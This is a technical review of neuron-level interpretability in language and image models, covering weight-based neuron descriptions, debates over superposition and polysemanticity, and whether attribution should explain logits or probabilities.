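The channels of a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B account for two quite different functions, one for each sign of its activation. On the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", a gate channel for "until" opens the gate. An in channel for the same word points away from the input, which makes the activation negative, at −4.53. The neuron therefore promotes tokens on the negative side of its output channels, such as "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". On computer code with minus signs and comparisons, it activates positively and promotes words like "negative" and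 "positive".

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and then write sentences that matched the description and sentences that didn't. A channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. They call the share that passed *faithfulness*. *Completeness* is how often a judge model, shown a text that activates the neuron, could tell the description of the best-aligned channel from four descriptions of other neurons' channels. They compared the channels with features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, using the features best aligned with each neuron's weights.

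| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Faithfulness: best SAE | Faithfulness: random | Completeness: ROTATE | Completeness: best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

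Guessing would give a completeness of 0.20. ROTATE does better throughout, but more than half of its Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. The completeness comparison also gives ROTATE some advantage, because ROTATE had 50 channels per weight vector to match with a text, while the SAE baseline had 15 features.

The usual way of reading a vector through the unembedding did much worse. Avrahamy and colleagues treated the top 50 tokens of a gate vector as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on. This scored 0.10 on faithfulness, below the random baseline. But the test covered only 20 neurons and averaged over many successive lists, so it is weak evidence against the first list, the one analysts normally read.

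In a sample of Gemma gate neurons, the median top token of a channel ranked 122,302nd out of 256,000 in the neuron's own token scores, close to the middle. Most of these tokens would seem unrelated to the neuron based on its full weight vector alone, so evidence that they are related has to come from the neuron's behavior.

Some of that evidence comes from ablation. Avrahamy and colleagues matched each strongly activating text to its best-aligned channel and subtracted that channel from the gate weights. The activation fell nearly to zero on matched texts and barely changed on the others. Choosing the best-aligned channel made some difference inevitable, but it didn't guarantee that one channel would account for almost the whole activation. On the output side, they inserted a neuron's output vector into the model in place of a token and had the model describe it. Removing a channel cut the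 share of that channel's tokens in the answers by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24%.

ROTATE's descriptions of whole neurons were most useful for moderate activations. In paired comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a judge preferred them to descriptions from an elaborate activation-based method 63% to 69% of the time. On the texts that activated the neuron most strongly, they roughly tied with a baseline that combined top examples with the neuron's top tokens. This is consistent with the weakness of top-example descriptions at moderate activations.

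Avrahamy and colleagues call ROTATE data-free. It does find channels without data, but the language model that wrote the descriptions also saw texts that activated each channel. ROTATE also takes much more compute than calculating cosines. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 6.7 hours on an H100 processor, so all 32 layers would take around nine days.

### Which inputs actually occur

A neuron's weights determine how it would respond to an input, but not whether that input ever occurs. The weights of the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B suggested activations of one sign, but Gerstner and Schütze found that its activations often have the other sign. A weight vector may also align with a token by chance. A model represents many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so some unrelated directions have to overlap.

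One remedy is to use the weights to propose candidates and a small amount of computation to check them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called WeightLens, applied to the features of transcoders, which are sparser replacements for MLP layers. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature reads from the residual stream with one vector and writes to it with another.

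WeightLens first compares a feature's reading vector with the embedding of every token and keeps the outliers as candidates. It then finds features in earlier layers whose output aligns unusually well with the reading vector, and adds their tokens to the candidates. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate and discards those that don't activate the feature.

In Gemma-2-2B, Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens descriptions with two sets of descriptions based on strongly activating texts. The WeightLens descriptions did as well or better when a language model used them to write text that should activate the feature. They did worse on *purity*, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on text that doesn't match the description. This is to be expected, because the method checks that the listed tokens activate the feature but can't find unlisted triggers.

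Many features didn't get a description. At least one token passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The rest may depend on context, so that no single token reliably activates them. Activation-based descriptions of these features were also poor, which suggests that they are hard to describe by any method. WeightLens still depends partly on data, since training a transcoder requires running the original model on a large body of text.

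Another remedy is to weight each connection by its average contribution over a dataset. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that when Ameisen and colleagues did this in 2025, the results often differed greatly from the raw weights. The averages are better evidence of what the model usually does, but they depend on the chosen texts, a dependence that reading weights was meant to avoid.

### Weights that refer to other hidden units

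In an image network, a weight between two hidden layers might connect neuron 89 to neuron 345, which is uninformative until both have labels. Voss and colleagues label them with feature visualizations, which are images generated to excite each neuron. They also multiply the weights of successive layers to get *expanded weights*, which link a neuron to earlier and more familiar units. The expanded weights of one neuron that detects a black-and-white center show that it responds to an absence of color in the middle of its field.

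Multiplying the matrices ignores the activation functions between them, which can hide a strong connection. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the same input a, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1, and a third neuron adds up their activations. The third neuron receives ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), which is the absolute value of a, so it gets 3 whether a is 3 or −3. The expanded weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, as if a had no effect. Voss and colleagues found this in neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. Fine texture on a given side can excite or inhibit such a neuron, depending on the context, and the two effects cancel in the expanded weights. The gradient on particular images reveals both effects, but this method requires images.

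For transformers, the vocabulary provides a common set of labels, but these labels fit some layers better than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, ROTATE scored 71% on faithfulness and 55% on completeness in layer 18, but 49% and 36% in layer 8.

A transformer neuron's input also depends on attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) works out part of this dependence for the first layer of GPT-2 Small from the weights and a single "calibration text".

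An attention head gives each earlier token a positive score and divides it by the sum of all the scores. This sum depends on the whole text, which makes it hard to read a token's effect from the weights. Gibson found six heads that spread their attention widely and whose scores depend only weakly on which tokens are present. For these heads, the sum stays fairly stable from one text to another, so Gibson measured it once on the calibration text and treated it as a constant. The weights then determine a fixed amount that each token in the context adds to a neuron's pre-activation, apart from a factor for the token's position.

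Sorting the vocabulary by these amounts shows what kind of context a neuron responds to. For neuron 704, the highest-ranked words include "British", "favour", "centre" and "BBC", and the lowest include "color", "defense", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It did not activate on the calibration text, so analyzing its activations on that text could not have revealed this distinction.

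Gibson compared the approximation with what the six heads actually contributed on 1,000 other texts. For the neurons selected as sensitive to context, the median correlation was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. The errors were larger on texts with an unusual proportion of very common words, such as the Bible, where the approximation was consistently too low. All the experiments together took less than ten minutes of computing. The approach would be harder to use on most current models because they encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, a scheme Gibson's analysis doesn't cover. The test also covers only the contribution of these six heads, with "the" substituted as the current token, not the neuron's complete activation.

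### Normalization

Layer normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer and before the unembedding. The effect of a fixed set of weights therefore depends on everything else in the stream. Gibson handles this by treating the divisor before the MLP layer as a function of only the current token and its position, which works because the divisor varies little once those two are fixed.

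Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the normalization divisor. Gerstner and Schütze describe *entropy neurons*, whose output vectors point in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Reading such a vector as a list of tokens gives nothing useful. But adding it makes the stream longer, and normalization then shrinks every other component. If the stream has length 3 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4, the new length is 5, so all the logits shrink to 3/5 of their previous values. For two tokens with logits of 4 and 2, the logits become 2.4 and 1.2, and the probability of the first token falls from 0.88 to 0.77. The neuron makes the model less confident without favoring any token. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found two such neurons, both in the last layer. ROTATE can't describe them, because it searches only for directions aligned with the vocabulary.

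Analysts often compromise by running the model on one input, recording the divisors and attention patterns, and holding them constant while tracing the effects of individual weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use this method for the part of their work that deals with context. The method works well for neurons that promote particular tokens, but it would assign almost no effect to an entropy neuron, which works by changing the divisor. To measure that neuron's effect, an analyst has to ablate it and let the model recompute the normalization.

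## What makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output on two unrelated prompts, one where the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one where it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone sorting neurons by the texts that activate them would have good reason to call this one polysemantic, even though it affects the output in the same way on both prompts.

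Shone and Dunlap use this neuron to show what activation-based descriptions can miss, since an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Its sign can also mislead. Like the "when" neuron in OLMo-7B, it promotes its word by subtracting its output vector, because its activation is negative whenever the gate is open.

Shone and Dunlap give three reasons for the field's move away from neurons: neurons can be polysemantic, models seem to represent the same concept differently in different layers, and recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap reexamined all three by looking at what neurons contribute.

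### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as a layer with n dimensions representing many more than n features, each as a direction. More than n directions can't all be at right angles in n dimensions, so they overlap, and each neuron "contributes to many unrelated features at once" (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). Some neurons may still represent a single feature, according to the same survey, because a network may give its most important features neurons of their own and compress the rest.

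A layer with two units can hold three features if it spaces them evenly around a circle. Suppose the units can take negative values and the features are cats, cars and poems:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poems | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features. To recover a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the two values with that feature's row and applies ReLU. If only cats are present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative errors to 0. If cats and cars are both present, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer recovers each feature at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features occur together.

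Toy networks learn arrangements like this, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out, but neurons can also be polysemantic without them. For example, two features can lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough dimensions and a rotation would give each feature its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes polysemantic neurons in models with spare capacity, and reports that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't prove superposition either, because methods of this kind can recover interpretable features without it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

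Under superposition, a neuron that serves two unrelated features generally adds some of both to the output whenever it fires, because it has only one output vector. Other neurons then have to cancel the unwanted part. For example, on an input with only cars, unit 1 has a value of −0.5 and contributes 0.25 to each of the readouts for cars and poems. Unit 2 contributes 0.75 to cars and −0.75 to poems, which more than cancels unit 1's unwanted contribution to poems. If most neurons worked like unit 1, an analyst would often find a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once.

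### Reading an output vector with the J-lens

Checking this prediction requires a way to tell which concepts an output vector carries. Scores from the unembedding alone leave out the effects of later layers, so they are less reliable for neurons further from the end of the model. Shone and Dunlap instead use the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

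A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of the final residual stream per tiny change in each coordinate at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over 1,000 prompts, and over every pair of positions in which the output comes at or after the change:

J = average of (change in final residual stream ÷ change in residual stream at this layer)

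token scores for an output vector w = unembedding × J × w

In the earlier example, the output vector (2, −1) had direct scores of 2, 1 and −3 for "cat", "dog" and "sat", whose unembedding vectors were (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Suppose that later layers, on average, add 2 to the second coordinate for each unit in the first. The vector then becomes (2, 3) after the last layer, and the scores become 2, 5 and 1. The neuron mainly promotes "dog", although its direct effect is strongest for "cat".

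Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many texts because a Jacobian from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that word in the prompt. The average also covers later positions, so the lens can show words that the model might say several tokens later.

The lens's readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and the basic version covers only concepts with single-token names. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it was better at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

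A token is also only a stand-in for a concept, as *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) cautions about directions derived from the J-lens. The lens has one score for "John", so it couldn't show any difference the neuron added between the evangelist and the password tool.

### "At once" and "ever"

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most neurons carry pieces of many unrelated features and depend on other neurons to cancel the errors.

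But a neuron can have two unrelated jobs without ever doing both at once. Suppose a gated neuron fires strongly on 1,000 tokens. On 900 of them it adds its output vector, which promotes words about cooking. On the other 100 it subtracts that vector, and the subtraction promotes words about law. None of the 1,000 cases would count as a mixture, yet most people would say that the neuron has two jobs.

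Later layers can also use the same output differently in different contexts. Suppose they pass the earlier output vector (2, −1) on unchanged in half of all texts and flip the sign of its first coordinate in the other half. The neuron then raises the logit for "cat" by 2 in half the texts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The averaged Jacobian gives "cat" a score of 0, so the J-lens would make the neuron look unrelated to cats.

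Both objections have partial replies. Shone and Dunlap don't rely only on the lens, since they also switch neurons off and check what happens to the output. The real later layers still process the prompt when a neuron is off, so the measured effect includes any use they make of the neuron that is specific to that context.

Tigges and colleagues come closer to testing "ever". They group the small circuits that a neuron takes part in into *modes*. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect, and the others have only a few. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare "tornado" mode. Such a rare mode would barely change a count of sampled cases, even if it mattered a great deal on the texts where it occurred.

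The share of cases in which neurons mix concepts is different from the share of neurons that mix them. A rate of 1% of cases could arise if every neuron were polysemantic at times, mixing concepts on one firing in a hundred, or if a few neurons mixed concepts constantly.

### Moving outputs and tracing facts

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers. A vector added in layer 10 is still in the residual stream at layer 20 unless something in between removes it. If layer 20 used different directions for the same concepts, adding the vector there would have a different effect. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

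This seems to conflict with the reason for the J-lens, which is that representations change between layers. Both can be true if most of the change happens near the start and end of the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that coherent readouts appear only after the early layers, and that abstract concepts are replaced in the final layers by the tokens the model is about to produce. Neurons in the many layers between may well share one set of directions.

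The result makes it less likely that the next layer uses an output vector in one way and a later layer uses it in an unrelated way. It doesn't rule out different uses in different contexts, because the vector could have the same range of uses in every layer.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Backup routes could explain this. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the correct answer's logit, which is 3 higher than the logit of the best wrong answer. Removing any one of them cuts the lead to 1, so the model still answers correctly. Removing two puts the correct answer 1 behind, and the model gets it wrong. An analyst who ablated neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

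The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. This is a good reason not to treat "distributed" as implying "uninterpretable", as people often do. The strength of the evidence depends on how loosely a concept can be connected to the fact and still count as related. A useful baseline would be the share of randomly picked, equally active neurons that the same judge would call related to the fact.

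Whether concepts are related also matters to the 1% figure. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes how an MLP layer that recalls a fact can turn one input direction into an output with strong components along several feature directions. For instance, a neuron that detects a footballer's name might add both the player's club and the player's country, which are related concepts.

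### One word or two concepts

The John neuron also raises the problem of what to count as one concept, because a shared word connects its two uses. Shared words explain a good deal of apparent polysemanticity on the input side too. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, give the example of a neuron that activates for both "lender" and "riverside". It may be responding to the word "bank" before the model has resolved which meaning applies.

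To separate the effects of words and meanings, one experiment compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. It used 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and measured how similar the MLP activations were within each pair at the last token of the target word. In all nine models, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

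They summarize the comparison in a ratio:

lexical ratio = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) ÷ (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

If a shared word adds F to the similarity, a shared meaning adds M, and the two effects are additive, the ratio equals (F − M) / (F + M). The ratio of 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B therefore means that word form accounts for about 73% of the range and meaning for 27%. In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so meaning's share grows with depth but stays smaller than that of word form.

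About 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. Every input in this test contained an ambiguous word, so the figure doesn't apply to text in general. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form in GPT-2, only 10.4% of the flagged neurons lost the label, averaged over layers. They consider this a conservative lower bound, but word form doesn't yet explain most of the flagged neurons. A shared word also can't explain the best-known polysemantic neuron in an image model, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

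Ablations gave mixed support for distinguishing neurons that track a word from neurons that track a meaning. In GPT-2, ablating neurons selective for one meaning of a word raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. But ablating random neurons lowered perplexity by 0.64 and 0.32 on the same two sets of sentences, so the 0.55 rise is weak evidence. The result for the second meaning is much clearer, at 2.62 against 0.10.

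Ait Hou and Hwa argue that a neuron for a word form shouldn't count as evidence of superposition, because it isn't compressing two concepts. By the same reasoning, a neuron that adds "John" on two unrelated topics has one function. But they also object to calling such units monosemantic for a *concept*, and this distinction matters when editing a model. They tested ROME, a method that changes a fact in a model by editing MLP weights, on individual meanings of ambiguous words. Restricting the edits to neurons that distinguish the meanings made them only slightly more selective, raising the score from 0.519 to 0.540. Editing the John neuron to remove knowledge of the password tool could likewise damage the model's answer about the Gospel.

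### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata reaches a similar conclusion to Shone and Dunlap, mostly from watching what neurons do in many contexts and how they grow. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, treating each sign of a neuron's activation separately, Cammarata estimates the following:

| What one sign of a neuron does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
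| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

The share of whole neurons with one main job would be lower. If the two signs were independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job for each sign, and those two jobs could still differ.

These estimates are far more optimistic than those from 2023. That year, an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model gave its median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and scoring have changed since then, so the numbers don't show how much more interpretable neurons themselves have become. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the 90% figure.

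Cammarata acknowledges that the figure is imprecise. It depends on the cutoff for weak activations, the layer, and what one counts as a single thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count together. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, looking at strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata treats such scores as rough indicators and thinks the important question is why several things share a neuron.

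Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns related to those it already detects, and these can lead to further patterns. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense given the one before it, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone reading the neuron's top examples could easily call it polysemantic.

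Looking at outputs can reveal other connections between inputs. For example, the seemingly unrelated places where Cammarata's Titanic neuron fires often come just before the word "boat". The labeling tool missed this because it used only the text before the neuron fired. As with the John neuron, different inputs had a common effect on the next word.

Recursive generalization is a risky explanation because a patient analyst can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. The "iy" story is persuasive because it specifies that "diy" should appear before "do it yourself" during training. A chain that an analyst makes up afterward, from the finished neuron, is much weaker evidence. A good test would be to have judges also propose chains for random pairs of inputs, then see whether they find the real neuron's chains more convincing without knowing which are which.

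It is also unclear whether a chain of related steps makes one concept. For predicting when the neuron will fire, "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" are still three patterns, because a description that named only one would fail on the others. *NeuronScope* (2026), which takes the activation-based approach, separates a neuron's triggers into distinct patterns. Its explanations predicted activations better than those from methods that write one description in a single pass. This result is compatible with Cammarata's account of how the three patterns came to share a neuron.

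### Is there still a case for superposition?

Some of the original evidence for superposition came from Cammarata, who now thinks it was misread. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

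Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that later researchers developed to help deep layers learn. The original had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but 99–100% of those in the new version are easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated things one would expect if a shortage of neurons caused the mixing.

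This is strong evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models. An image classifier may need only broad categories, and a small one can treat all sports cars alike with little loss of accuracy. A language model has to store a vast number of separate facts, and if it merges two people's birthplaces, it will get at least one of them wrong.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a compromise in which something like superposition exists in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, like the half-strength cats and cars above, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and points out that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents,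 finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. That count supports the view only if VPD doesn't miss many active subcomponents.

The dimensions of an ordinary model make the compromise plausible. OLMo-7B has 86 MLP neurons for every coordinate of its residual stream. If even a tenth of those neurons add distinct concepts, the stream has to carry more than eight times as many concepts as it has coordinates, so their directions must overlap. Clean neurons would then require superposition in the stream. Evidence that neurons are readable therefore gives no reason to expect that the stream's coordinates are readable too, or that researchers who work on the stream can do without learned features.

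The objection from testingthewaters, that findings about neurons depend on the texts used, applies to sampled outputs as much as to top activations. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so new text can't change its contents, but new text can make the neuron fire with the opposite sign or lead later layers to use the vector in ways that the average over ordinary prompts doesn't reflect.

In practical tests, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as detectors, which depends on what makes them fire, and to steer a model, which depends on what they add to the output. They chose the neurons using the examples that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered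 the model about as well as trained methods did. This is consistent with neurons being cleaner in what they add than in what makes them fire, but detection and steering are different tasks, and the trained methods may be better at one of them.

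## Class logits and probabilities as the quantity to explain

Any measure of what a neuron adds to the output depends on which output the analyst chooses. The John neuron in Llama raises one token's logit, but a neuron can raise a token's logit and still make that token less likely. Researchers who study image classifiers have dealt with this choice since at least 2013, mostly when making *heatmaps*, which show what parts of an image influenced a class score. Their arguments apply to hidden neurons because the gradient of a score with respect to a neuron's activation follows the same rules as the gradient with respect to a pixel.

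### Logits are pre-activations

The last layer of a classifier has one output neuron for each class, and a class's logit is the pre-activation of its output neuron. In the three-neuron network, the output neuron for A has input weights (2, 1, −1), which are the first entries of the hidden neurons' output vectors. No ReLU follows, so a logit can take any value, including negative ones. Output neurons usually have a label, which is the name of a class or a token. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with a network trained on labeled images, and they point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that they knew from the labels which neuron to study. Researchers with an unsupervised network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron for a given class.

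Softmax takes the place of an activation function here, but it uses every logit to compute each probability, whereas ReLU acts on each neuron separately. *Feature Visualization* describes logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given the evidence.

### What raises a probability

The logarithm of class c's probability is its logit minus log S, where S is the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k. The gradient of log S is the sum of p_k∇z_k, where ∇ means "gradient of". Since the gradient of p_c is p_c times the gradient of log p_c,

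∇p_c = p_c × (∇z_c − Σ p_k∇z_k)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the same form for a classifier built from equations, and concludes that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds this average.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to

∇p_A = p_A(1 − p_A) × (∇z_A − ∇z_B)

At x = (1, 2), the gradient of logit A is (1.5, −0.5) and the gradient of logit B is (−1, 1). The probability of A is 0.622, so its gradient is 0.235 × (2.5, −1.5) = (0.59, −0.35).

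Suppose a hidden neuron has the output vector (1, 3) for the logits of classes A and B. Measured by logit A alone, the neuron looks like evidence for A, but it raises B's logit more and so makes A less likely. A neuron with the output vector (5, 5) would strongly affect both logits but change neither probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023) discuss this second case in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* They warn that two networks with the same probabilities could rank two such neurons in opposite orders by their effect on a logit, even though neither neuron affects the prediction.

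### Saturation

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks quickly as the network becomes more confident:

| Logit A − logit B | Probability of A | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

If a neuron adds 1 to logit A per unit of activation and nothing to logit B, the gradient of A's probability with respect to that activation is 0.25 when the network is undecided between the two classes. When the logits are 10 and 0, the gradient is 0.000045. An analyst comparing these gradients could conclude that the neuron matters least where the network is most certain.

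In a two-class network, saturation shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so an analyst can correct a heatmap by rescaling it. Rescaling stops working when the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives the example of an axolotl that the image network ResNet-18 recognized with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The heatmap for the logit highlighted the animal, but the heatmap for the probability did not. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer that uses them rounds this probability to exactly 1.

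Language models are often almost certain of the next token, so the problem affects them too. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a model's output back to its components, explains logits partly for this reason. It mentions a possible remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax. Dividing logits of 10 and 0 by 10 raises the factor from 0.000045 to 0.197, but the analyst is then explaining a much less confident prediction than the one the model made.

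Using the logarithm of the probability helps when the probability is close to 0, but not when it is close to 1, because the factor 1 − p remains. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which is about tracing a model's answers to its training documents, compares this with the log-odds:

log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = z_c − log(sum of e^(z_k) over the other classes)

With two classes, the log-odds of class A equal logit A minus logit B. Their gradient with respect to the logits does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. The gradient with respect to an earlier part of the network, such as a weight, can still be small for other reasons.

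### Adding the same amount to every logit

Saturation is a reason to prefer logits, but the gradients of logits can change even when the probabilities do not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input, g, to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^g, which cancels. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of g.

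Adding 10x₁ to both logits of the three-neuron network has these effects at x:

| Quantity | Original network | After adding 10x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (A, B) | 1.0, 0.5 | 11.0, 10.5 |
| Probability of A | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Gradient of logit A | (1.5, −0.5) | (11.5, −0.5) |
| Gradient of logit B | (−1, 1) | (9, 1) |
| Gradient of logit A − logit B | (2.5, −1.5) | (2.5, −1.5) |

Logit A depends three times as much on x₁ as on x₂ in the original network and 23 times as much in the altered one, but both networks give the same probabilities on every input.

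A single extra hidden neuron with input weights (1, 0), no bias, and output vector (10, 10) can make this change where x₁ is positive. Ablating it on x lowers logit A from 11 to 1, a much larger effect than any other neuron has, but the probability of A stays at 0.622.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a real classifier in this way. In VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet, they summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines a convolutional layer's activations, weighted by the gradient of a class score.

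The logit heatmaps of the altered network highlighted the upper left corner, whether the image showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The probability heatmaps didn't change. Lerma and Lucas tested only a few images, as a proof of concept, but it follows from the algebra that the probability heatmaps will stay the same on any image. Further training wouldn't undo the change, because the added term has no effect on the loss and so receives no gradient. Lerma and Lucas suggest that an attacker could tamper with a shared model like this to undermine confidence in it, and that users would find the tampering hard to notice because all the predictions would be the same.

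### Logit differences and centered logits

The analyst can easily avoid this problem by subtracting one logit from another, which cancels anything added to every logit. Arora and colleagues used the difference between the logits of two verb forms to find their agreement circuit.

Another solution is to subtract the average of all the logits from each one. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) describes how to build this into the weights by averaging the weights across output neurons and subtracting the result from each one's weights. In the toy network, the weights for A change from (2, 1, −1) to (1.5, 0.5, −1) and those for B from (−1, 0, 1) to (−1.5, −0.5, 1), while the probabilities stay the same.

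Centering can change which hidden neurons look important. On x, neuron 2 contributes 1.5 to the original logit A and neuron 3 contributes −0.5. Their contributions to the centered logit are 0.75 and −0.5, so neuron 3 looks two-thirds as important as neuron 2 instead of one-third. The logit difference gives the same ratio, with contributions of 1.5 and −1.

With more than two classes, these measures differ in what they compare a class with. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes splits most of its probability between two breeds of terrier. A centered logit compares one breed with the average of all classes, most of which aren't dogs, so it may mainly reveal the features that make something a dog. The difference between the two terrier logits shows what separates the breeds. The log-odds are a useful compromise when the analyst doesn't want to choose a rival class, because their gradient weights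 the other classes by probability.

### Does ordinary training cause the problem?

A deliberately altered network doesn't show that logits are misleading in ordinary networks. For each logit, the gradient of the usual training loss is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients add up to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the output neurons' weights. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) observes that training doesn't encourage a classifier to relate image features to a shift shared by all the logits.

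But without this pressure, the loss also doesn't remove a shift once it exists. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales the update to each weight separately, so the updates to the output neurons no longer have to cancel. And even if the average weights stay fixed, the activations they multiply can change.

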